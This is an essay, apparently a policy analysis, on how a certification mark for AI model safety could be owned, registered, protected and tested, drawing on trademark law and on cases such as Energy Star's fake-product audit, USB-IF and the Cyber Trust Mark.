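Jezebel, a fashionable kosher restaurant in New York, was certified by a local rabbi. In 2012 it sought the better-known OU mark of the Orthodox Union, the largest kosher certifier in the United States. The Union did not object to the food, but would certify the restaurant only if the owners changed the name, which belongs to a wicked queen in the Bible. They renamed it JSoho, and it closed within a year, though it had also changed chefs and received mixed reviews. Under its registration, the mark certifies only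 that the Union's rabbis have supervised the production or the service. In its public material, the Union discusses food and says that the mark on a package does not cover the text on the label.

The film case concerns *Henry: Portrait of a Serial Killer*, a violent independent film that the MPAA rated X in the 1980s. Most cinemas would not show X-rated films, so the producer, Maljack, released it without a rating and sued. Maljack said the MPAA had given the milder R rating to films at least as gory, and had treated Maljack worse because it was not a member. A federal appeals court let Maljack pursue a claim for breach of contract, according to Rubin, so a refused applicant may have a remedy outside trademark law.

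One film proves little, since violence is hard to compare. Fromer also cites better evidence, a study by David Waguespack and Olav Sorenson that compared MPAA ratings with scores from Kids-in-Mind, a website with no financial ties to studios. Among films that were neither very mild nor very extreme, those from major studios were 24.2% less likely to get an R than independent ones. The gap shrank to 7.1% after the researchers allowed for the independents' taste for controversial material. The remaining gap might reflect favouritism, or the major studios might be better at arguing their case. The makers of *South Park* said the MPAA gave them no guidance on how to improve the rating of an earlier independent film, but sent a detailed list of cuts when they made a film for a studio.

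The Swiss watch standard is quite clear, but Fromer objects to how it changed. A SWISS MADE watch needs a Swiss movement (the mechanism that drives it), and Swiss parts once had to make up at least 50% of the movement's value. The threshold rose to 60% after pressure from watchmakers, some of whom wanted Swiss parts to make up 80% of the whole watch. Smaller Swiss firms that relied on cheaper foreign parts said the aim was to drive them out of the market. Larger firms said companies were designing watches abroad and exploiting the rules.

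AI certifiers could easily run into the same difficulty. Suppose a consortium of companies that sell online access to their models decided to test downloadable models with their safeguards removed. The rule would have a good safety reason, since users can remove the safeguards, but it would also make the mark much harder for the members' competitors to get. An outsider could not tell from the rule which reason had persuaded the consortium.

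Fromer doesn't want the government to write every standard. The Department of Agriculture took over a decade to agree on rules for "organic", and critics soon called them misleading or out of date. She proposes procedures instead:

- certifiers disclose the test they actually apply, and the USPTO checks that it is clear;
- companies and consumers can comment on new and revised standards;
- the USPTO presumes that a revision is harmful until the certifier gives a plausible good reason for it;
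- certifiers publish their decisions with reasons, and offer appeals; and
- the government audits a random sample of decisions and looks harder for antitrust violations.

She raises some of the objections to her argument in her own article. She accepts that each of her cases has an innocent explanation. Kosher diners may well want a restaurant to be suitable in more than its food, and film ratings may depend too much on context to reduce to rules. A rival certifier could also offer a fairer mark, but she doubts this happens often, because new certifiers have to build a reputation and applicants face costs when they switch.

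Rubin gives a reason for vague certification statements other than favouritism. The law forbids material changes to a registration, and he thinks any change to the statement that alters who qualifies would probably count as material. A certifier that put precise limits in its statement would therefore have to register another mark to change them. The draft statement for "Safety Evaluated" avoids this by referring to the evaluations and thresholds in "the certifier's standard". This is the kind of flexibility that worries Fromer, but an AI certifier needs it because evaluations from a year ago are often too easy for new models.

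Her procedures, adapted for AI, would make the flexibility more tolerable. The USPTO already asks certifiers for revised standards when they file to keep a registration alive, but those filings come years apart, and an AI standard might go through several editions in between, so the certifier would have to publish each edition itself. It couldn't publish the exact test questions, because developers could train models to answer them and some questions about biological weapons are too dangerous to release. It could publish the limits, the scoring method and its reasons for refusing a model, and let an outside auditor see the questions.

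### Government owners

A government agency doesn't compete with AI developers and doesn't have to depend on their fees. But its priorities can change with an election, as Energy Star's recent history shows.

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed a budget with no money for Energy Star at the EPA. Michigan Public's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026) reports that EPA head Lee Zeldin told Congress he supported privatising the programme and was already meeting organisations that wanted it. Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that a private company would step in if people found the label useful. More than 1,000 manufacturers, home builders, advocacy groups and local governments had signed a letter asking the administration to keep the programme. Companies that had built the label into their marketing were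 among its strongest defenders.

Congress then passed a budget package that funded the programme, by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, and the president signed it. The provision, quoted in *ENERGY STAR at the Crossroads* (Reott, 2026), sets aside at least $33,024,000 for Energy Star. But the EPA had lost experienced staff, and an official of the U.S. Green Building Council, which had campaigned for the programme, said that new products were taking longer to certify.

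Within weeks, on March 3, 2026, the EPA and the Department of Energy signed an agreement to move the programme to the Department. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *DOE's Energy Star Takeover and Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift*, the agreement runs for ten years and does not explain what role the EPA will keep or whether the EPA's appropriation can follow the programme. The agencies had 90 days to write a transition plan and took almost six months. EPA's *ENERGY STAR* page says that the plan, released on August 28, covers ownership of the trademark and the running of the programme, and that the move will be complete by July 2027.

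The change may do no harm, since the Department of Energy already develops the label's test procedures and enforces mandatory efficiency rules for many of the same appliances. But it required no new law, because the Energy Star statute leaves the division of work to agreements between the two agencies. The statute also requires them to preserve the label's integrity. An agency-run AI mark would have no such requirement unless Congress passed a similar law.

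The U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, another federal mark, has run into more difficulty. It is a voluntary label for the security of connected household devices, such as baby monitors and security cameras. A code on the label will link to details such as how long the maker promises security support. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up the framework in March 2024. It planned to keep ownership of the programme and let private companies, called label administrators, handle the applications. It conditionally approved 11 administrators and chose UL Solutions as the lead.

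In June 2025 it emerged that Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, had ordered a national security investigation. The investigation covered UL and other administrators of the FCC's cyber label programme and looked at possible ties to China, including testing sites there (Nextgov/FCW, *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program*, 2026). The FCC paused the programme, citing UL's joint venture with a Chinese firm (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator*, 2026). Another administrator, CTIA Certification, withdrew in August (FCC, 2026). UL withdrew as lead on December 19.

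The replacement, announced on April 13, 2026, is the ioXt Alliance, an American non-profit that certifies the security of connected devices. Under the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026), the Commission keeps "ultimate control and oversight". ioXt recommends standards and testing procedures, runs publicity and deals with the other administrators. In October the FCC proposed further rules, under which manufacturers would have to renew each certification every three years, and baby monitors, cameras and children's products might face more frequent checks (*FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products*, 2026). Comments are open until December 23. When DiMolfetta (2026) reported that Olivia Trusty, the commissioner now in charge of the rollout, hoped products with the mark would reach shoppers within a year, the scheme was more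 than two and a half years old.

UL had plenty of experience in testing, but its international business made it unacceptable to the mark's owner. An AI certifier could expect at least as much suspicion, because its laboratories would hold detailed evidence of how well particular models can attack computer networks.

Many states own marks too. Rubin thinks the Lanham Act treats them too strictly, because Congress designed the four grounds for cancelling a mark to prevent anticompetitive conduct, and states often have other reasons for refusing a product. Alaska's Division of Agriculture grants the ALASKA GROWN mark to plants grown in the state but refuses it to legal cannabis growers because it fears losing federal funds. The motive is sensible, but on Rubin's reading the refusal breaks the rule against discriminatory refusal. Colorado lawfully excluded marijuana in the certification statement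 for its own mark, but it probably can't drop the exclusion if public opinion changes.

An American agency that certified AI would face this choice over Chinese developers. If it cited national security to refuse a Chinese model that met every threshold, it would be in Alaska's position. It could instead follow Colorado and exclude Chinese models from the start, since the USPTO does not examine whether a standard is discriminatory. Buyers would then need to know that a model might lack the mark for reasons unrelated to its performance.

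Rubin wants Congress to let states depart from the rules for reasons of public policy, and to apply the ban on certifiers selling the goods they certify to each agency separately. At present, Idaho's Department of Agriculture owns a mark that appears on meat sold by the state's university, which may break the ban. He argues that appeals, courts, the press and public funding would help protect a state certifier from capture by companies. These are advantages over a private body, though Energy Star had most of them in 2025 and still came close to losing its budget. He suggests that California could take a leading role in certifying emerging technologies. California is a plausible owner for an AI mark because many developers have their headquarters there, but those developers could also lobby it more easily than anyone else could.

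### Who pays the certifier

Most private certifiers depend on fees from the companies they certify. UL Solutions does, and it has also had outside shareholders since it listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024, though a non-profit, UL Standards & Engagement, kept control. The ban on making certified goods doesn't threaten UL's marks, because UL sells testing and certification. In 1990 a federal appeals court also rejected a manufacturer's claims that UL had lost control of its marks and allowed them to be used for purposes other than certification. But depending too heavily on customers is not a ground for cancelling a certifier's mark.

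Fromer argues that certifiers treat larger companies better because those companies have more products to certify and can pay more. Non-profit status doesn't remove the incentive to favour them. The Orthodox Union, a non-profit, gets 90% of its funding from kosher fees and uses the money to support synagogues and youth programmes. The MPAA charges according to a film's production cost. Jonathan Barnett, a legal scholar whose work Fromer discusses, worries instead that established certifiers neglect to check carefully because they face little competition.

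For AI, Barnett's worry seems the more serious. By 2012 the Orthodox Union had over 4,300 clients and could easily afford to lose a restaurant. A certifier of the most capable AI models might have fewer than ten clients. If it refused to certify one, it could lose much of its income and public visibility, since a mark that OpenAI or Anthropic had abandoned would be hard to sell to others.

Public money reduces the problem, but governments don't always provide it. The FCC says it will commit no funds to running the Cyber Trust Mark. ioXt has to estimate its costs, which it shares with the other label administrators. By contrast, Alaska charges manufacturers $25 a year for each product line that carries its MADE IN ALASKA mark, up to $75, and the state's budget supports the agency behind the mark. In the United Kingdom, according to Fromer, the government reviews certifiers' fees so that they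 don't shut out companies that would otherwise qualify.

The least risky owner for "Safety Evaluated" is probably a non-profit that no developer controls. Developers' engineers could comment on the standard but would have no vote on it and no part in interpreting it for a particular model. Each applicant would pay a published fee before testing, with no refund if the model failed. The certifier would also need some income that developers could not withdraw, from a government grant or an endowment. Otherwise it could not afford to refuse the mark to one of the largest developers.

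## Choosing words and a symbol that can be registered

Even a non-profit with secure funding and no ties to developers could fail to register "Safety Evaluated", because the words describe what the mark certifies. American trademark law protects words more strongly the less they describe the product. Mitchell's *"Open Source" Is Nobody's Property* (2020), a lawyer's essay on a similar dispute, gives the usual examples. Invented words such as KODAK get the most protection, followed by ordinary words unrelated to the product (APPLE for computers) and then words that only hint at a quality (GREYHOUND for buses). A descriptive term gets no protection until buyers associate it with one owner, and a generic term, which is the name of the product itself, such as "car", never gets any.

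### Why "safety evaluated" is descriptive

A mark is merely descriptive if it immediately conveys a quality, feature, function or characteristic of the goods. "Safety evaluated" is descriptive because a buyer would immediately understand that somebody has evaluated the model's safety. It isn't generic for AI models, because it isn't a name for them. But "safety evaluation" would be generic if the certifier tried to register it for the testing service itself.

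The USPTO's appeal board has rejected most of the counterarguments a certifier might make. Heavner and Segers describe an application for a logo containing the words CERTIFIED GORILLA FRIENDLY, for crops, hotels and tours that met conservation guidelines. The applicant argued that the public had no settled understanding of "gorilla friendly", that the phrase was ambiguous, that its two words clashed, and that other applicants had registered "friendly" marks freely. The board rejected every argument and added that a term can be descriptive even if only the applicant uses it. An AI certifier would have a harder time because developers already describe their models as "evaluated".

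In another case, a veterinary association applied to register VETERINARY TECHNICIAN SPECIALIST, and the board used the association's own certification statement as evidence that "specialist" was descriptive. The draft statement for "Safety Evaluated" refers to "the safety evaluations listed in the certifier's standard", so an examiner could likewise use it as evidence that "Safety Evaluated" is descriptive.

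The USPTO will therefore probably refuse an application for the words alone. It can register a logo that contains them once the owner disclaims the words, which means stating that it claims no exclusive right to them apart from the mark as shown. According to the American submission to WIPO, examiners ask for a disclaimer of words that describe the certified goods or the certification programme itself, so "certified" would need one too. The gorilla applicant agreed to disclaim all three words but never filed proof that anyone was using the logo, and the application lapsed.

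Energy Star avoided most of this trouble. "Energy" is descriptive, so the EPA had to disclaim it, but the name as a whole is distinctive. A drawing can also make a mark distinctive, unless it is a generic symbol such as the chasing arrows for recycling. A plain tick or shield would probably do little to make an AI mark distinctive.

### What developers could still write

A certifier that insisted on the words could try to prove acquired distinctiveness, meaning that buyers have come to see the phrase as the sign of one certifier. USPTO's *Changes in Requirements for Collective Trademarks and Service Marks, Collective Membership Marks* (2015) allows three kinds of proof: an active registration of the same mark for similar goods, five years of substantially exclusive and continuous use, or other evidence such as surveys, advertising figures and press coverage.

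The veterinary association had apparently used its phrase exclusively since 1995, and it submitted the names and promotional pages of sixteen certified users. The board still found this evidence too weak for such a descriptive phrase, partly because it could not assume that many customers had seen the pages. An AI certifier couldn't even show exclusive use of "Safety evaluated before release", so under trademark law any developer may write that on its model's page.

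In 2017 a Mexican council won the right to register "tequila" as a certification mark, over an American importer's objection that the word was generic. In the council's survey, 55.4% of respondents believed that tequila is made in Mexico, and the council showed that it had approved the other companies' uses in evidence. Federal rules also helped, because since 1973 they had reserved the word for spirits made in Mexico under Mexican law. Federal rules for gruyere, by contrast, never restricted where the cheese could come from. Both disputes were about geography, so they are only a rough guide for AI, but they suggest that a regulation defining "safety evaluated" would do more than years of advertising to help a certifier keep control of the phrase.

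Even if the certifier acquired rights in the phrase, section 33 of the Lanham Act would still protect descriptive fair use, where a company uses words in good faith, and not as a mark, only to describe its own goods. In 2004 the Supreme Court held, in a dispute between two makers of permanent make-up, that a company relying on this defence need not prove that nobody will be confused. A developer could write "Two outside laboratories evaluated this model for safety in March" in a system card. It would be at greater legal risk if it put "SAFETY EVALUATED" in a badge beside the model's name, because that looks like a mark.

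Nominative use means using somebody's mark to refer to that mark or its owner. A developer could write "We have not applied for the Safety Evaluated mark", or compare its model with one that has the mark. American appeals courts disagree about the exact test, but they generally ask whether the writer needed the mark to make the point, used no more of it than necessary, and avoided suggesting that the owner approved.

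One of the leading cases concerns a certification mark, CISSP, for people who pass an examination in computer security. A training company advertised one of its instructors as a "Master CISSP". He did hold the certificate, but the certifier had no "Master" level. In 2016 the federal appeals court in New York revived the certifier's lawsuit and held that nominative use isn't a complete defence, only something to weigh with the other evidence of confusion. An authorised user of an AI mark could get into similar trouble by advertising its model as "Safety Evaluated Gold". (If any of these sentences were false, false-advertising law would apply whoever owned the words.)

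### What USB-IF owns

One of USB-IF's logos contains the words "Hi-Speed Certified USB" and a stylised plug. According to the registration details reproduced in trademarkregistration.app's *HI-SPEED CERTIFIED USB*, USB-IF disclaims "HI-SPEED" and "CERTIFIED USB", which are all the words in the logo. This registration therefore gives USB-IF rights in the logo as a whole, but not in any of the words on their own.

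The logo also appears to be a service mark, despite the word "certified". USB-IF registered it in class 42, for designing and testing other companies' electronic products. Under *37 CFR 2.45*, the federal rule on certification mark applications, certification marks belong in Classes A and B. The only exception is for applications that reach the USPTO through the international registration system, but USB-IF filed this one directly.

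A service mark identifies who provides a service, in this case testing. USB-IF therefore didn't have to give the USPTO a certification statement or a copy of its standard to register this logo, and the four special grounds for cancelling a certification mark don't apply. USB-IF could refuse the logo to a cable that had passed every test without endangering the registration, although the refusal might raise antitrust questions.

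The disadvantage is that the registration covers testing services rather than cables, and doesn't specify which tests a cable with the logo has passed. USB-IF also registered *CERTIFIED USB* for both goods and services. The USPTO cancelled the goods registration in July 2024, but the services registration is still live. USB-IF owns dozens of other marks, so it may have other ways to take action against a fake logo on a cable.

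USB-IF does own certification marks, but they are words that need no test. USB-IF (2026) lists the requirements for each of its signs, and notes that "USB Type-C", "USB-C" and "USB4" have United States registrations as certification marks. An untested product can carry quite a lot:

- the words "USB Type-C", "USB-C", "USB4" and "USB 2.0 Type-C", if the product complies with the specification and its maker has signed USB-IF's licence;
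- the USB Type-C charging logo, on a host such as a laptop that follows the specification;
- a logo showing the speed of a port, on a host whose chips are certified, even if the host isn't, under USB-IF's *USB Performance Logo Usage Guidelines* (2024); and
- the plain trident symbol, which any compatible device may use according to the chip maker FTDI's *USB Device Testing and Marking* (2009).

A product can carry a logo containing the word "certified" only if it passes USB-IF's tests and appears on its public register, the Integrators List. USB-IF charges companies that aren't members a $3,500 administration fee. Under USB-IF's *USB Logo Usage Guidelines* (2024), the word "certified" is an integral part of the Hi-Speed logo, and makers may not remove it.

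Most shoppers presumably ask for a "USB-C cable" and never look for the logo. But a cable can carry that name when only its maker has checked it, so the best-known certification mark in the system may rest on the maker's own declaration. An AI certifier should avoid this by licensing its name and symbol on the same terms, and only after testing.

### "Open source" and "OSI Certified"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) tried to control the descriptive phrase "open source" and gave up. OSI approves software licences that meet its definition of open source, which broadly means that anyone may read, change and share the code. Software in the Public Interest, the non-profit behind the Debian operating system, had applied to register "open source" before OSI existed. According to a post on a Unix history mailing list, TUHS (2021), it applied in 1998 for a certification mark.

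Ownership of the application was soon in dispute. Tech Monitor's *Open source initiative gives up on trademark* reports that Bruce Perens, who had paid the fee himself, moved to OSI and assigned the mark to its co-founder Eric Raymond, while Software in the Public Interest maintained that it still owned the mark. The application lapsed in 1999. In an announcement on June 16 that year, preserved in Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Certification* (2007), Raymond attributed this to the words rather than the ownership dispute. He said OSI had found "virtually no chance" that the USPTO would register them because they were too descriptive, and that OSI's own success in popularising the phrase was partly responsible.

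The Open Source Initiative (OSI) announced a replacement, "OSI Certified", which software companies could use if their product had an approved licence. It told buyers to look for that mark, and said it would have to rely on "market pressure" to protect the phrase "open source". "OSI Certified" doesn't seem to have lasted, as OSI's list of trademarks now includes its name, its logo and "OSI Approved Open Source License", but not that mark. Mitchell found that OSI had to disclaim "open source" in the registrations that contain it.

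Mitchell declares an interest, since he calls software open source without asking OSI and has been criticized for it. But his main point is easy to check against OSI's own announcement. He also found companies and programmers using "open source" in 1993 and 1996, before anyone applied to register it. "Safety evaluated" is likewise already in use, but its most prominent users are large companies with lawyers.

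### The American application

The certifier first has to decide which drawings to file. Penn State's *Step-by-Step Guide to Registering a Certification Mark in the United States* (2025) explains that a standard character drawing protects wording in any font, size or colour, while a special form drawing protects wording together with its design. A certifier with a distinctive name should file both, because somebody could copy the name without the symbol.

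The USPTO wants the certification statement to begin with set wording that ends in "certifies that the goods/services provided have", so the draft for the AI mark needs a small change to read "certifies that the goods provided have met the thresholds in the certifier's standard, in tests by a laboratory independent of the developer". It should also say that the tests covered the model version named beside the mark. The certifier should get the wording right before filing, because the ban on material changes applies even while the application is pending.

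An applicant whose mark is already in use must attach its certification standard. An applicant that only intends to use the mark doesn't have to attach one when it files, which would suit an AI certifier that hasn't settled its thresholds. Either applicant must declare that it doesn't produce or sell the goods it certifies, and swear that it controls the mark's use, or that it is entitled to and genuinely intends to. The USPTO accepts the sworn statement on control without requiring proof that the certifier has a laboratory or expert staff.

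Most of the difficulty is in the specimen, the example of the mark in use. The Software Publishers Association tried to register CERTIFIED SOFTWARE MANAGER and sent in a certificate with those words on it. The board thought people would read them as the holder's title, and the association had not supplied its standards either. The body that certifies nurse anaesthetists did better with CRNA. Its certificate stated that the nurse had satisfied the requirements, and it had brochures that patients might read. Caps, aprons and shoelaces with the letters on them didn't help, because they showed patients nothing about what CRNA meant. (The board agreed that CRNA worked as a certification mark, but still refused to register it because it was descriptive.)

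For AI, a good specimen would be a developer's release page that shows the mark beside the model's name and version, with a line saying that the model met the certifier's thresholds. The certifier's website would not qualify, because the certifier is not an authorised user.

A certifier that files before it has any authorised users gets a notice of allowance if nobody successfully opposes the mark. It then has six months to show use, and can buy extensions up to a total of three years. At least one developer must pass the tests and display the mark in that time. USB-IF filed proof of use for its Hi-Speed logo almost a year after the notice, and received the registration more than four years after applying.

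### Registering abroad

Developers sell their models worldwide, so the certifier would need to register its mark in more than one jurisdiction. The European Union, the United Kingdom and China all have certification marks, but their rules differ in important ways.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | EU Trade Mark Regulation | Trade Marks Act 1994 | Trademark Law and the rules made under it |
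| Can certify | Quality, materials and other characteristics, but not geographical origin | The same, and geographical origin | The same, and geographical origin |
| Limits on the owner | May not supply goods or services of the kind certified | The same | May not use the mark on its own goods |
| What the office wants to see | Rules for using the mark, including how the owner tests products and supervises use | Similar rules, which the registrar must approve, and competence to certify | Similar rules, and details of the experts and testing equipment available to the owner |

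American law might allow a developer to certify only other companies' models, but the EU and British limits rule this out because the developer would still be supplying products of the kind it certifies. The British and Chinese offices also check whether the owner is able to certify, while the USPTO mostly relies on the applicant's oath. These differences don't make "safety evaluated" easier to register, since all three systems normally refuse descriptive words unless they have acquired distinctiveness.

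A foreign certifier should also be careful about which kind of mark it registers at home. Under the examiners' manual, the USPTO will not base an American certification mark on a foreign registration for an ordinary trademark. The manual also warns that "collective" has a different meaning in some countries.

### A name for the invented mark

The certifier could call its mark "Loadline". A load line is the mark on a ship's hull that shows how low the ship may safely sit in the water. The name suggests a limit that someone has set and checked, but it doesn't describe an AI model, so it should be registrable if a search finds no similar mark for software or testing. The symbol could be three upright bars that stop short of a horizontal line, one for each of the three hazards in the first edition of the standard. The words "Safety Evaluated" could appear underneath, with a disclaimer.

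To have a word it can own, the certifier would have to spend money teaching buyers what the name means, since it would mean nothing to them at first. Putting "Safety Evaluated" under the symbol makes the teaching easier, but it may also lead some buyers to think the words alone are the mark.

With the name and symbol registered separately, in Classes A and B, the certifier's position against a developer without permission would be roughly this:

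| What the developer publishes | Could the certifier stop it under trademark law? |
|---|---|
| "Loadline certified" | Yes |
| "LoadLine Tested" or "Load-Line Safe AI" | Very probably, since buyers would assume a connection |
| The three bars and line, above the words "Safety Checked" | Probably, depending on how close the drawing is |
| "Safety evaluated" or "independently safety evaluated" | No |
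| "Certified safe" | No |
| "This model does not carry the Loadline mark" | No |
| "Met Loadline's limits in our own tests" | Uncertain |

The last of these would cause the most arguments. Because the certifier publishes its limits, a developer could run similar tests itself and report the result truthfully. It would need the name to identify the limits, which favours nominative use. But many readers would notice "Loadline" and miss "our own tests", and after the CISSP case a court might well count that against the developer. The certifier could improve its chances in such a case by publishing the limits under a plain title, such as "Standard 1, first edition", and using "Loadline" only for the mark. Developers could then use that title when reporting their own results.

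## Testing applicants before granting the mark

Once the Loadline certifier has a registered name and a published standard, a developer can apply for the mark, claiming that its new model meets the limits. The certifier must then decide whether to accept that claim, ask for a report from a laboratory it has approved, or test the model itself.

| Way in | Cost | Speed | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
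| Self-declaration | Almost nothing for either side | Often a day or less | The certifier sees only what the applicant writes |
| Approved laboratory | The applicant pays the laboratory, and the certifier pays to vet laboratories and read their reports | Depends on the tests and the laboratory's queue | The laboratory's customer is the applicant |
| Certifier's own tests | The certifier needs its own experts and equipment | Slowest when many applications arrive at once | One team does everything, and nobody outside checks its work |

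Self-declaration is a defensible choice because most makers don't want to be caught lying. Testing by the certifier gets expensive quickly. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009) describes a study in which the office, the EPA's internal watchdog, bought 150 electronic products and had a federal laboratory test them. The study cost $489,338, or about $3,300 per product, including staff time for planning and writing it up.

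### Twenty invented products

Until 2010, Energy Star relied mostly on companies to declare that their own products qualified. In June 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, began an undercover investigation to find out what a dishonest company could get certified. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes the results.

The investigators invented four manufacturers and gave them websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. Energy Star accepted all four as partners within two weeks. Nobody phoned or visited them, and in two cases nobody looked at the company's website before accepting the company. Under Energy Star's rules, a new partner should not have been able to download the product label until it had a qualifying product, but the investigators could download it before any of their products had qualified.

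They then applied for the label for 20 products that didn't exist. On paper, every one of them met the published requirements. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two, and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended. The approved products included:

- a computer monitor, which took less than 30 minutes;
- a refrigerator, which was on Energy Star's website within 24 hours;
- a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20% more efficient than the best one on the list (somebody at Energy Star emailed to ask if the figure was right, and the investigators replied that it was);
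- a room air cleaner, whose picture on the company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it; and
- an alarm clock that ran on petrol, stood 18 inches tall and was, according to its description, "surprisingly quiet".

The clock went through an online system that alerted a person only when the numbers looked odd. Its numbers were plausible, and EPA officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the description. Real companies found GAO's fake companies on the Energy Star website and tried to buy from them. One asked to place large, recurring orders for a power adapter.

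### Why the controls failed

Only four of the 20 products needed any outside verification. The investigators claimed that the Home Ventilating Institute, a trade body, had tested their ventilating fan. Officials checked with the institute, learned that it hadn't, and rejected the fan. They also rejected a light bulb because it had no test results from an accredited laboratory.

The air cleaner was supposed to have a UL file number to show that it met an ozone safety standard, but the investigators left the space blank. When an official asked whether the product met the standard, the investigators said yes by email, and Energy Star approved it without contacting UL. The fourth product, a string of decorative lights, came with test results from a laboratory the investigators had made up, and Energy Star never replied.

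A requirement for outside testing stopped a fake product when officials insisted on evidence from the tester, but failed when they asked the applicant for it. An AI certifier could easily make the same mistake by accepting a laboratory's report attached to the developer's application. The laboratory should send its report directly to the certifier.

Officials told GAO that Energy Star had other protections. They tested some products already on sale, and manufacturers tested each other's products and reported cheats. This sometimes worked. Complaints from competitors led to a 2008 agreement between LG and the Department of Energy (DOE) on how to test some of LG's refrigerators. Officials also thought that the law against making false statements to the government would deter lying. But the warning on the application forms cited the wrong title of the U.S. Code, and some forms had no warning.

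GAO's investigation showed that a fraudulent company could easily get the label, but not how many real companies had done so. GAO did not test the controls on products already in shops, and its 20 products were not a random sample. The investigators chose them to probe the system and made some deliberately absurd.

### How real products performed before 2011

Two other studies from the same period tested real products. The EPA Office of Inspector General bought two each of 60 labelled models of DVD and audio equipment, monitors and printers. All but one of the models met the standard, and the inspectors found no evidence that self-declaration was letting failing products get the label.

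That is a good result for self-declaration, but the standard may have been too easy to test manufacturers' honesty. The inspectors also bought 30 products without the label, and 18 of them would have qualified for it. A manufacturer has little reason to lie about meeting a standard that most unlabeled products meet.

Household appliances did worse. In a pilot programme that began in 2010, DOE (2012) had independent laboratories test one unit each of 239 labelled models. It looked more closely at the 44 models that missed the Energy Star standard by more than 5%, and eventually referred 24 models, 10% of the total, to the EPA for failing. The rate was 17% for room air conditioners and 22% for freezers, although DOE tested only 18 freezers. Some of the failures may have been manufacturing faults or optimistic measurements rather than lies.

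### The 2011 reform

The EPA and DOE had already agreed in September 2009 that accredited laboratories should test every product, and they moved faster after GAO published its findings. *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* (Wendt, 2010) reports that by April 10, 2010 they had stopped approving products through self-declaration or the automated system.

The permanent replacement began on January 1, 2011. An EPA-recognised laboratory tests the product, and a separate EPA-recognised certification body reviews the results and decides whether the product qualifies. An accreditation body must have checked both organisations. EPA officials told GAO that year that they expected manufacturers to have enough laboratories to choose from, and ENERGY STAR now has more than 500, along with over twenty certification bodies.

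After the reform, a manufacturer's own unaccredited laboratory can still run the tests if it joins a witnessed or supervised testing programme, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*.

GAO interviewed 23 manufacturers for a follow-up report in September 2011, and almost all said the new system had made taking part more expensive. Some small companies said the cost might discourage them, and one maker of specialty products said companies like it would have to drop out. Almost all of the 23 still planned to stay in the programme, though some might submit fewer products. GAO warned that the sample was too small to represent all manufacturers. Retailers, states and utilities mostly liked the change, and officials from one state agency expected a "huge positive impact" on consumer confidence.

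### Did outside certification work?

Certification bodies now retest some labelled products every year, which provides figures from after the reform to compare with the earlier ones. The 2012 figure comes from Contracting Business' *AHRI's EPA Energy Star Compliance Rate Reaches 97%* (2013), and the 2023 figure from EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024).

| When | What was tested | Share that met the standard |
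|---|---|---|
| 2008–09, before the reform | 60 models of electronics and office equipment | 98% |
| 2010, before the reform | 239 models of household appliances | About 90% |
| 2012, after the reform | Products across the programme | 93% |
| 2023, after the reform | 1,218 models across the programme | 94% |

The table doesn't establish whether the reform raised compliance, because the products differ from row to row and the EPA has tightened many of its standards. The later samples also include some products chosen because of suspected problems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026), at least half of the retested models must be chosen at random, but the rest can be chosen because of earlier failures, high sales or a tip from a competitor.

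The 2023 failures were also concentrated in lighting products, which made up only about a tenth of the tests but 45 of the 74 models the EPA disqualified that year. The comparison is inexact because some of the 74 had failed in an earlier year. Outside certification evidently didn't keep poor lighting products from getting the mark.

GAO's *Energy Efficiency* (2013) examined 1,238 retests from 2011 and part of 2012 to look for waste. It found 11 cases in which the EPA's programme and DOE's both tested the same model in the same year, but it gave no failure rate. The best way to find out whether the reform worked would have been to submit the petrol-powered clock again, and none of these studies did anything like that.

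The reform probably made GAO's trick much harder, since an applicant now needs a real product or a dishonest laboratory. There is less evidence that it changed how honest manufacturers' products perform. Preventing that trick would matter less for AI, because the big developers' models clearly exist. The certifier would mainly worry about developers that test their models leniently and believe the results.

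### USB-IF's route

USB-IF relies on approved laboratories but keeps the final decision for itself. USB-IF describes the usual route as follows:

1. The company registers its product and answers questions about it. USB-IF uses the answers to decide which tests the product needs.
2. The company chooses a laboratory from those that USB-IF has authorised to run those tests.
3. The laboratory accepts or declines the product. If it accepts, the product gets a test number.
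4. The company and the laboratory agree on a price and a date without USB-IF.
5. The laboratory runs the tests and sends the data to USB-IF.
6. USB-IF reviews the data and emails the company to say whether the product has passed.
7. A product that passes goes on the public register. If the company has also signed the trademark licence, it can use the logo.

USB-IF doesn't set the price of laboratory testing, and Microsoft tells device makers that it can vary between laboratories. USB-IF members can instead have their products tested free at a workshop, which USB-IF's own teams run in a hotel for about five days, roughly once a quarter. There are also shortcuts for products that closely resemble a certified one, or that another company has already certified and now supplies for resale.

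When USB-IF has no finished test plan for a type of product, it doesn't certify that type. USB-IF's *Independent Test Labs* lists products with security messages as a current example. An AI certifier should likewise leave out of its standard anything it can't yet test, and say so beside the mark. For instance, it should leave out deception if experts can't agree on how to measure whether a model deceives its users.

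### What an AI laboratory needs

A laboratory testing a USB device needs the device, the test specification and some measuring equipment. A laboratory testing an AI model also needs the developer's cooperation, because the model usually runs on computers that the developer controls.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues, 2024) compares the kinds of access an auditor might have. With black-box access, the auditor can only send prompts and read the answers. White-box access includes the model's inner workings, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training), so the auditor can attack the model more effectively and see what further training would bring out. Auditors can also ask for "outside-the-box" information, such as documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests, which helps them decide where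 to look. The paper argues that auditors of the most advanced models have mostly had only black-box access, and that this isn't enough for a rigorous audit.

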